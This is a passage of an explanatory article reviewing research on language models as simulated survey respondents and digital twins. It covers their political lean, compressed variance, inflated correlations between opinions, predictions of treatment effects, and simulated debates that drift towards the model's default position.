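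Pew also has a stake in the question, since much of its work is polling people, and it writes in the report that it believes speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. But it sells no rival product, and its conclusion about toplines and subgroups agrees with Verasight's.

In THESEUS, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 points for the population as a whole. Morris and colleagues seem to disagree with Pew about the kind of error. They report that the simulated answers of party groups moved towards an even split, with Republicans not far enough right and Democrats not far enough left, while Pew found differences between the parties that were too large.

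Pew's finding concerns demographic groups and Verasight's concerns parties, so the two contradict each other less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues found no such flattening among Black voters, young people or college graduates, all of whom lean strongly Democratic. They call this a paradox, but the design of THESEUS may explain it, because it took race, age and education from real census records but estimated party statistically.

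Separate statistical models predicted each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote, so simulated Republicans may have had liberal views or a past vote for Kamala Harris more often than real ones. Suppose 90 per cent of real Republicans and 5 per cent of real Democrats approve of Trump. If a fifth of the simulated Republicans have profiles that otherwise resemble those of Democrats, even a perfect language model would produce an approval rate of only 73 per cent among simulated Republicans. A digital twin built from a real person's survey record avoids this problem because it normally has the party and ideology that the person reported.

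How researchers collect the model's answers probably matters too. If a model gives a certain kind of person a 70 per cent chance of approving of Trump, THESEUS counts 70 per cent approval among such people. A researcher who asks for one answer per person and always gets the most probable one will count 100 per cent. Using single answers can therefore make a moderate tendency look nearly unanimous, which is the kind of error Pew reports.

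Verasight's first test supports this explanation. GPT-4o-mini predicted answers for personas that included the party real respondents had reported. The simulation exaggerated support for both sides on zoning, and Futurism reports that it overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. Verasight therefore found exaggeration with one design and flattening with another. The two tests also used different language models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the design and how much from the model.

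### Matching individuals and other countries

Digital twins should match individuals better than coarse personas do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained a person's full survey record, a summary, only demographic facts, or nothing about the person. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins' answers correlated more closely with their human counterparts' answers than those of demographic personas did, but the correlations were modest overall.

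The twins also tended towards stereotypes, for example by answering as an average woman instead of as the particular woman described. They were more accurate for people with higher education and incomes. One possible cause is that a twin gives the model's default answers when the profile provides little guidance. Models without a persona resemble better-educated Europeans more closely than others, so their default answers would more often be right for better-educated people.

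Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which has an unusually large amount of published polling for models to learn from. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, compares 600 real participants in the United States and Egypt with simulated ones. It uses GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4, each prompted at three levels of detail, for a total of nine simulated datasets per country.

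The simulated participants accurately reproduced the overall pattern of approval, but they were less accurate on individual questions and matched individual people poorly. Their answers were much less accurate for Egypt than for the United States. The choice of model made a notable difference, but the amount of detail in the prompt made little.

Two countries are too few to show why the models did worse on Egypt. Their training data may have included less Egyptian polling, or their default answers may be further from Egyptian opinion. In either case, success with American voters is weak evidence that a silicon sample will work elsewhere. This agrees with the earlier finding from GlobalOpinionQA that naming a country in the prompt didn't make models represent all publics equally well.

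### Errors that match the default stance and errors that do not

If a left-leaning default stance caused most of the error, simulated people would usually be too far left, whatever their party. Some results fit this prediction. In Verasight's first test, the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. According to FiftyPlusOne, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' daily answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 election campaign, and every model overestimated how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris, often by a large margin. In the experiment by Motoki and colleagues, GPT-4's "average American" was also too far left.

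THESEUS only partly fits the prediction. Its simulated Republicans were too far left, but its simulated Democrats were too far right, and a left-wing default can't explain the Democrats' shift. Such a default, added to the general flattening, would have increased the error for Republicans and reduced it for Democrats, but the error was about 2 points larger for Democrats. These averages include "don't know" answers and questions without a clear left and right side, so they don't rule out a lean on particular topics.

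Many of the largest errors have no obvious political direction. They include overestimating or underestimating how many people had heard about Venezuela, and simulating too few people without an opinion. Peng and colleagues' twins were more optimistic than real people about human behaviour and technology. Scimex calls this an ideological bias, but such optimism isn't distinctively left-wing. These errors can still distort a study, such as one on trust in new technology.

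Pew found especially large errors for Republicans, as one would expect if simulated Republicans are pulled towards a left-leaning default. The large errors for Black adults are harder to explain this way, because most Black Americans vote Democratic and should be closer to that default. In Verasight's first test, simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump even more than real ones did. A left-leaning default could cause that error, but so could a tendency to exaggerate whatever is typical of a group. A group that mostly votes Republican, such as white evangelical Protestants, would be a better test, because a left-leaning default would make its simulated members too liberal, while exaggeration would make them too conservative.

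## Whether the errors of simulated respondents form a worldview

If a simulation is off by 12 points on the average question, the cause could be a worldview, machine bias or a badly worded prompt. Checking the direction of the errors across many topics can help researchers distinguish these explanations, which they can't do from the size of the errors.

### A test of direction

To run the test, a researcher scores the error on each topic so that a positive number means the simulated people are too far left. The mean of these signed errors measures the simulation's overall lean, while the mean absolute error measures the average size of its errors. Here are three invented simulations, with errors in percentage points.

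| Topic | Consistent lean | Machine bias | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +12 | +15 | +20 |
| Taxes | +9 | −12 | −10 |
| Gun control | +11 | +9 | +15 |
| Pensions | +8 | −14 | −5 |
| Mean signed error | +10 | −0.5 | +5 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When the errors lean consistently in one direction, the two means are the same size, as one would expect from a worldview. With machine bias, the individual errors are larger but nearly cancel out. The mixture is harder to interpret, because an audit that averaged over topics would find a left lean even though half of the errors point right.

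Four topics are far too few for a reliable test. If a coin flip decided the direction of each error, all four would point the same way one time in eight. Random errors of 12.5 points would typically leave a signed mean about 6 points from zero after four topics, 2.5 points after 25 and 1.25 points after 100. Closely related questions add less information than these figures imply, so ten questions about immigration are closer to one topic than to ten. Researchers should also repeat the test within each party, because opposite errors for Republicans and Democrats can cancel out.

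### A different direction on every topic

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of human respondents. The models' errors followed the machine bias pattern, and the researchers concluded that models can't yet replace people in research on opinions and attitudes.

They also wanted to know whether the errors amounted to a social bias, meaning that the models favour a particular group's opinions. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a French reader's notes on the first preprint, quotes their standard of proof, which is that a researcher has to show that the model "consistently favors the position of a person or of a group". Distance from the human average isn't enough, because noise also produces it.

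The models did not meet that standard. On each question, their answers covered only a small region of social space, and that region differed from question to question. For example, a model might answer like young graduates on immigration and like retired farmers on pensions. No single group holds both sets of opinions, so the errors can't come from one group's views. Varying the social characteristics in the prompts hardly changed the answers, and the changes didn't consistently match the differences between real people.

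*Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that this result contradicts the hypothesis that models mainly reflect dominant social groups. The result is evidence against models reflecting one dominant group on all topics, but a model could still have learned its answers on immigration from one group's writing and its answers on pensions from another's.

According to the preprint, the errors come mainly from the low variance of the answers. Low variance can also make the direction of the errors look random. Suppose a simulation gives every respondent the majority's opinion. If 60 per cent of real people support a left-wing policy, 100 per cent of simulated respondents will, an error of +40 points. If 45 per cent support another left-wing policy, none of the simulated respondents will, an error of −45 points. The simulation matches the majority's opinion on both issues and has no political lean,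 but its errors are large and point in opposite directions.

The preprint's title ended with "Generative Large Language Models Have a Worldview of Their Own". The published version dropped the phrase, which was sensible because positions that change direction from topic to topic are close to the opposite of a worldview.

### The same test on European attitudes

Suchecki and Florès published the data needed to run the test on newer models. For each of their 15 questions from the European Social Survey, they report how far the average simulated answer was from the average human one, in standard deviations of the human answers. Seven of the questions have a fairly clear left and right side. In the table, positive numbers mean the simulated Europeans were, on average, to the left of the real ones.

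| Attitude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The government should reduce income differences | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Allow immigrants of a different ethnic group | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Feel personally responsible for reducing climate change | +0.66 | +0.54 |
| Disagree that obedience is a top value for children | +0.41 | +0.58 |
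| Disagree that the country most needs loyalty to its leaders | +0.81 | +0.09 |
| Mean signed error | +0.39 | +0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Thirteen of the 14 errors point left, which looks much more like a consistent lean than like machine bias. However, the seven questions cover only four subjects. Suchecki and Florès also listed the answer options in the same order every time, so a tendency to pick options by their position in the list could have contributed to this pattern.

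The other eight questions make a purely political explanation less convincing. Both models made the simulated people slightly less religious than real people and about as satisfied with life. The remaining six questions, on trust and political involvement, have no obvious left or right side, but the errors on them were at least as large. Simulated people were more interested in politics than real people, by 0.79 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini, and more confident that they could take part in it. GPT-5-mini's respondents thought other people were much fairer and more helpful than real Europeans do, by more than 1 standard deviation on both questions.

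Suchecki and Florès cautiously suggest that the models may shift towards socially desirable answers, as earlier research found they do when they infer that someone is evaluating them. This explanation fits the errors as a whole better than a left-wing worldview does, since people of any party may want to seem well informed and kind about their neighbours. Much of the pattern would also fit the answers of a well-educated European. The exception is redistribution, which better-educated and better-off people generally support less than others do, but which both models' simulated respondents supported more than real respondents did.

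### Why audits and simulations can disagree

Audits of models without an assigned persona mostly find a left lean, which seems to conflict with the machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues describe. The conflict may come partly from the choice of questions, since audits tend to use ones that divide left from right, whereas Boelaert and colleagues covered a wider range of attitudes. When a question doesn't divide the parties, a model's errors on it can't favor one of them.

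Averages can also hide exceptions on political topics. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) compared a language model's judgements of the political slant of news articles with human labels. The model leaned left on most topics but clearly right on a few. An audit would report a left lean on average, but a researcher simulating opinion on one of the exceptions would get a rightward error.

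The age of the models may also matter. The machine bias preprint appeared in April 2024, when many models still had strong preferences for particular answer labels, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had shown. Such a preference can produce machine bias without any opinions, because the direction of the error depends on which answer comes first.

Persona prompts can change the direction too, and the evidence for this is more direct. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They started without a persona, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time, up to 395 combinations.

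When given no persona, GPT-4 and the largest Llama most often answered that women should always be able to obtain an abortion. Adding sex, race and education to the persona did not change the most common answer, but adding religion changed it to permitting abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Among real respondents, about 50 per cent chose the more liberal option and 23 per cent the more restrictive one. The same model can therefore simulate a liberal or a conservative public, depending on whether the personas include religion.

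A model's answers for the groups in a population imply a different overall result from the one it gives when asked about the whole population directly. This can't happen in a real survey, where the answers of Protestants, Catholics, atheists and everyone else add up to the answers of the whole sample. Li and colleagues call this property structural consistency. Without it, a model's worldview is hard to infer from simulated data.

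These explanations are compatible. The most plausible reading is that recent models have a real lean on some issues that divide left from right, and that on most other questions the direction of their errors depends on the answer options and the persona.

### How simulated answers lose their variety

Studies have found low variance, the other half of machine bias, far more consistently than random direction. This variance compression means that simulated answers differ from one another less than real people's answers do. Suchecki and Florès show where variation is lost by splitting the variation in answers into two parts. The first is what a person's profile predicts, such as a difference between younger and older people, and the second is everything else, including differences between people with the same profile. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the total human variance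 set to 1.

| | Predicted by the profile | Not predicted by the profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Simulated people differ too much across profiles and too little within the same profile, so a silicon sample can exaggerate the differences between groups and understate those within them. Suchecki and Florès call this strong influence of the profile over-determination. Checking only the total variance can miss it, since Gemini's answers varied more than the human ones on six of the 15 questions.

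This result is compatible with Boelaert and colleagues' finding that social characteristics barely affected the answers, because the European personas also included 21 personal values, such as the importance of following rules. In GPT-5-mini's answers, country and social characteristics together accounted for about as much variation as in the human answers (0.118 and 0.119), but the values accounted for almost five times as much as they did in the human answers. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile produced more variation in each model's answers than the total variation in real people's answers. Two thirds of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation on that question came from how much the persona valued following rules.

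Repeating the questions doesn't restore the missing differences. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's personas three times, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the variation in real people's answers that their profiles leave unexplained.

Li and colleagues propose that models lose variety because they aim for accuracy. Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member of the group is:

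match = Σ pᵢqᵢ

If p₁ is the largest share, this sum can't exceed p₁, and the model can reach p₁ only by always giving the most common answer (unless there is a tie). In a group that splits 70 to 30, a simulation that reproduces the split matches a random member 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the majority answer matches 70 per cent of the time. On the real question about immigration, weighted by population, the true distribution of answers scored 0.45, always giving the most common answer scored 0.59, and GPT-4 scored 0.55. A researcher who selects simulations by their accuracy will therefore tend to select those with too little variety in their answers.

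The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how developers train base models. That training uses the penalty −log p, which is smallest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. A base model that put 99 per cent on the majority answer would incur a large penalty on the other 30 per cent of cases. The hypothesis fits post-training better, which rewards the model for a single response that a rater likes. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs much less diverse than training on example answers alone. They add that this result doesn't prove that post-training compressed the answers in their own data.

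A preference for the most common human answer also does not explain some of the most extreme cases. Gemini answered "quite interested" in politics for 80 per cent of its respondents and GPT-5-mini for 89 per cent. Among real Europeans, the most common answer was "hardly interested", at 35 per cent, while 33 per cent were "quite interested". A further 20 per cent were "not at all interested", which the models answered for only one simulated person in a thousand.

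Models may instead choose the answer that looks most correct. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), characters with detailed backgrounds each chose one option in a scenario, without seeing the others' choices. In 85 per cent of cases their choices concentrated on a single option, usually the one that seemed rational. The more clearly a scenario had one rational answer, the more concentrated the choices were. But the characters also chose alike when asked about taste and identity. Their food preferences had a concentration of 0.96, where 1 would mean that everyone chose the same option. Questions about food have no rational answer and little to do with left and right, so neither correctness nor politics can fully explain the loss of variety.

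Stereotypes are another likely cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them, so a simulated member of a group resembles a general idea of the group more than any particular person in it. Raising the temperature does not reliably fix this, because it adds random variation instead of the experiences that make members of a group disagree.

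Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that personas became harder to tell apart as their descriptions became more complex, both in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the term "persona collapse" for the loss of differences across a whole simulated population, and found it in all eight models it tested on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions. The models that followed individual personas most faithfully produced the most polarised populations. Two fine-tuning methods meant to improve personas made the collapse worse. Collapse also varied by task, so a model could lose most differences in personality and still give comparatively diverse moral judgements.

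Even a perfect statistical model would compress the variation in people's answers somewhat. If a profile explains 19 per cent of that variation, the best predictions from it will have only 19 per cent of the variance. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared four language models with conventional statistical models on European attitudes to AI. The statistical models, trained on real answers, predicted individuals best and came close to the human averages, but, as expected, their predictions varied much less than the real answers. Among the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals. Others sometimes reproduced the spread of opinion better, but a wider spread could come with a badly wrong average.

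### Correct averages with wrong correlations

A simulation can match the average and spread of real answers to every question and still misrepresent how opinions correlate. In this invented example, 100 real people and 100 simulated people say whether they support income redistribution and whether they support more immigration.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Support both | 30 | 45 |
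| Support redistribution only | 20 | 5 |
| Support immigration only | 20 | 5 |
| Support neither | 30 | 45 |

Both policies have 50 per cent support in both columns, so comparing the percentages would reveal no error. But the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2 among the real people and 0.8 among the simulated ones. A researcher who used the simulated data would conclude that hardly anyone wants both redistribution and less immigration, although a fifth of the real people do.

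Suchecki and Florès found this kind of excess agreement between attitudes across their 15 questions. They measured it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the answers contain:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation table, and each one is the amount of variation that one pattern accounts for. For two questions with correlation r, they are 1 + r and 1 − r. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.92 for the real people and 1.22 for the simulated ones, so the simulated answers come close to measuring a single attitude. On the 15 real questions, the ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

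Part of the reason may be that the models rely on the same few values for many questions. How much a persona valued equal treatment was the strongest influence on GPT-5-mini's answers about redistribution, immigrants of a different ethnic group, and whether most people are fair. It accounted for 67 per cent of the predictable variation on redistribution, compared with 14 per cent in the human answers, where country mattered most. Each simulated person therefore has a more consistent outlook than a real person. But that outlook differs from one persona to another, so the consistency doesn't show that the model itself has a worldview.

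*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also reports a restricted range of answers and inflated correlations between questions. Researchers could easily mistake these correlations for a strength, since they normally want questions that measure the same attitude to correlate well.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested variety and political structure separately. They started with choices that 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil had made between pairs of policy proposals. They then gave the same pairs to models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, with a persona that stated each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. They used the choices to place people and proposals on a map for each country, and measured how widely the people were spread.

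In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the human variance, and it stayed below the human level in all 270 repeated fits of the map. The exact size of the gap should be treated with caution, because three facts are too few to tell many people apart and the models gave their most probable answer in most of these tests. In Chile, the models matched the real person's choice 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Always predicting the more popular proposal was right 68 per cent of the time on a held-out part of the same data.

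The political structure depended heavily on the prompt. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 per cent of the models' choices. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then added a few words to the personas for one Qwen model, stating which end of the left–right scale meant "extreme left" and which "extreme right". This changed 20 to 28 per cent of its choices, depending on the country.

Labelling the scale also reversed the simulated political divide in Chile. The researchers measured how strongly each proposal separated left-wing from right-wing people, then correlated the real and simulated results. With the proposals in their original order, the correlation was −0.44 without the labels and 0.41 with them. Without the labels, the simulated left tended to favour proposals that the real right preferred, as might happen if the model partly reversed the scale. The researchers chose this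 model and this change after seeing the earlier results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Still, it is hard to attribute the original divide to a worldview when labels were enough to reverse it. The labels also made the simulated Chileans even more alike, reducing their variance from 6.2 to 1.6 per cent of the human level.

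## Simulated experiments, debates and belief change

Researchers often want to know how much a message changes people's opinions. They show the message to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then subtract the second group's average answer from the first's to get the treatment effect. A simulation could get every opinion wrong and still get the treatment effect right, because an error that is the same in both groups cancels out.

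### When a lean cancels out

Let T be the real average with the message and C the real average without it, and let b(T) and b(C) be the simulation's errors in the two groups. Then:

simulated effect = (T + b(T)) − (C + b(C)) = (T − C) + (b(T) − b(C))

The simulated effect is correct whenever the two errors are equal, even if they are large. In this invented example, a message raises Republicans' support for a carbon tax, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

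| Invented Republicans | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Simulation with a fixed lean | 55 | 65 | +10 |
| Simulation that reacts too strongly | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Simulation near the end of the scale | 95 | 100 | +5 |

The simulation with a fixed lean overstates support for the tax by 15 points in both groups, so the difference between them, which is the message's effect, is still correct. In the next row, the same lean also makes the simulated Republicans more willing to accept an argument for the tax, which doubles the effect. In the last row, they already support the tax so strongly that the message can hardly increase their support.

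Always taking the model's most probable answer causes a different problem. If the message raises the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.65, every simulated person says yes in both groups, and the measured effect is zero. If it raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, everyone says no without the message and yes with it, and the measured effect is 100 percentage points.

A model's political persona can change how it reacts to persuasion techniques, as Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse real tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half of the tweets used techniques such as slogans, name-calling or appeals to fear. Models with a left-leaning persona gave these tweets an average of 2.41 and the others 3.36,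 while models with a right-leaning persona gave both kinds an average of 3.43.

The two personas rated ordinary tweets almost equally, so comparing only those ratings would not have revealed the difference in their reactions. In a sample split evenly between left and right, persuasive tweets would score 0.47 points lower on average. If a quarter of the right-leaning personas reacted as the left-leaning ones did, the average drop would be 0.59 points.

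The differences were much smaller on news articles, where persuasive passages scored 0.12 points lower with the left-leaning persona and 0.16 points higher with the right-leaning one. The study had no human participants, so real left-wing and right-wing readers may differ in the same way. The persuasive tweets also differed from the others in content, so the models may have reacted more to what the tweets said than to the persuasion techniques.

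### Predicting the results of real experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in each condition and calculated the effects from those responses. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

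The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between simulated and real effects remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't be the main explanation. But the simulations systematically overstated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error, since it would be 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly twice the real one. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

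Summaries sometimes make the result sound even stronger. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the effects after adjustment for measurement error. A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72 per cent of the variation (0.85²), and 91 per cent would require an adjusted correlation of about 0.95. They may have reported an adjusted correlation of 0.91 as a percentage.

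Variance compression could explain some of the overstatement where researchers express effects in standard deviations. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25, but 0.33 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 15. Effects may also be overstated because the treatment text reveals what the researcher expects to find and the model produces it, which would be a form of accommodation.

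Later experiments mostly confirm that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments, mainly with GPT-4o. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed in terms of lives lost, whether they see a costly military incident as deliberate, and whether they reject a proposal because an adversary wrote it. The simulated individuals matched the human result in all three. When simulated people discussed the questions in groups, the effect had the right direction in five of six comparisons.

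Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because an earlier benchmark had found it relatively restrained in foreign policy, so GPT-4o's success suggests that a model with a dovish default can still reproduce people's hawkish biases, as expected if the lean largely cancels out. But the human results had been public since 2022, and the risk experiment uses a famous puzzle about an epidemic, so GPT-4o may have learned the answers in training.

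Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78 per cent accuracy. Predictions were less reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A researcher planning a new experiment has no real treatment effect to compare with the simulated one, and may instead check whether the simulated people's ordinary answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this check can mislead. They had three models answer for each of the 59,508 people, in 62 countries, who took part in an experiment where each person saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message.

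The models' answers differed from the real person's by 24 to 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost the same as the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions. But the treatment effects they simulated were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. The models were also small and fairly old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

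Prompts that make simulated answers more realistic can make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji selected prompts using only people who had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to beliefs and then to behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently do well on the realism check.

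Part of the problem was that the models linked attitudes too closely to behaviour. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11. In the simulated data, it was 0.39 with the standard prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. In a simulation, a message that changes people's beliefs but not their behaviour would therefore seem to change both. This error resembles the inflated correlations between opinions in simulated surveys, and a political lean isn't needed to explain it.

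Current models predict treatment effects well when researchers ask for them directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 effects was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Its forecasts were only slightly too spread out, since a forecast 0.10 larger corresponded on average to a reported effect about 0.086 larger.

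This is estimation rather than emulation, because the model forecasts a result without simulating participants. It shows that current models contain a good deal of information about how people respond to interventions, but not that simulated respondents have improved. Researchers who need only the size of an effect therefore have a reason not to simulate participants.

### Digital twins in 19 new studies

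The largest test of digital twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Toubia and 21 co-authors, combined experiments from published research with new ones. Its 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part. GPT-4.1 then acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions.

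The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether a twin scores high when the person does.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
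|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of extra answers hardly improved the model's accuracy, although they helped it tell people apart. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking ten random people. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero.

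People are also hard to predict. The researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same profiles and other participants' answers to each new question. Even with data from 650 participants, the model's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had no other participants' answers to learn from, did about as well as this model did with roughly 180 participants. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is low, but a fair part of the shortfall comes from the limits of the profiles.

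The researchers identified five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no profile than to those of their human counterparts. The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of personas based only on demographic facts, even though the twins were based on much more information. The third is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people who were educated or well-off, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

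The fourth distortion, ideological bias, covers a mixture of positions. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and trustworthy. They also favoured government regulation of hidden fees more and were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, both of which fit a left-wing lean. But they agreed more that people should take care of themselves, and they rated people who donate to both political parties more highly. On technology, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also rated creative ideas lower when told that a human had produced them.

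Columbia DAPLab, which includes several of the researchers, describes a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive results. The list in the mega-study is less clearly partisan. "Blue-shift" may refer to the group's related work on personas written by language models, where the model's lean could enter through the descriptions it writes.

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, is especially damaging in experiments, because many experiments study irrational behaviour. For example, adding an option to a list can change people's preference between the others, but the twins failed to show two well-known effects of this kind. People also often stick with whatever option is preselected (the default effect). The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment.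 Replicating famous studies is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will predict the results of a new one.

### Debates that drift towards the model's position

A model's default stance could affect a simulated debate more than a single simulated answer, because each statement in a debate becomes part of the prompt for the next, so small effects could add up. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then set up debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant was told only "You are an American", to show the model's default. After each round, all the participants rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10.

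The default participant's rating stayed about the same, and the partisans' ratings moved towards it. When the default rating was close to one party's, the other party's representative moved furthest. When it was between the two, both partisans moved to the middle. This also happened when the default participant was absent, so it can't have persuaded them. Even two simulated Republicans debating each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme.

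Agreeableness could explain why two opponents meet in the middle, but not why two Republicans move away from their shared position. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 answers written from one party's perspective and reran the debates with the same life stories. The participants then drifted towards that party's position. This is good evidence that the model's default position caused the original drift, at least in the models of that time.

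A year later, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1, and still found the drift. Simulated Republicans generally moved towards the Democrats' positions, while Democrats and neutral participants hardly moved. On some topics, however, participants from the same party became more extreme together. Another language model scored the debates, which makes the exact positions less certain.

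Newer models differ in whether they drift. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each was assigned a firm position for or against the subsidies, and a six-item questionnaire measured their views on a scale from −1 to 1. In all five models tested without discussion, every simulated person stayed on their assigned side when answering the questionnaire repeatedly.

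Discussion changed this for some models. With Claude Opus 5, 40 per cent of the participants ended up on the other side, and the standard deviation of positions was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard deviation was 0.39 with discussion and 0.58 without. But with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the participants stayed in two separate camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Participants therefore held their positions better with the older OpenAI model than with the newer one, so we can't assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

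Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues measured the loss of the assigned position, not movement towards the model's own position, so their results don't show that Taubenfeld's explanation still applies. The study also covered only two economic issues, with three to five runs per model. The models ranked similarly on the second issue, a four-day working week.

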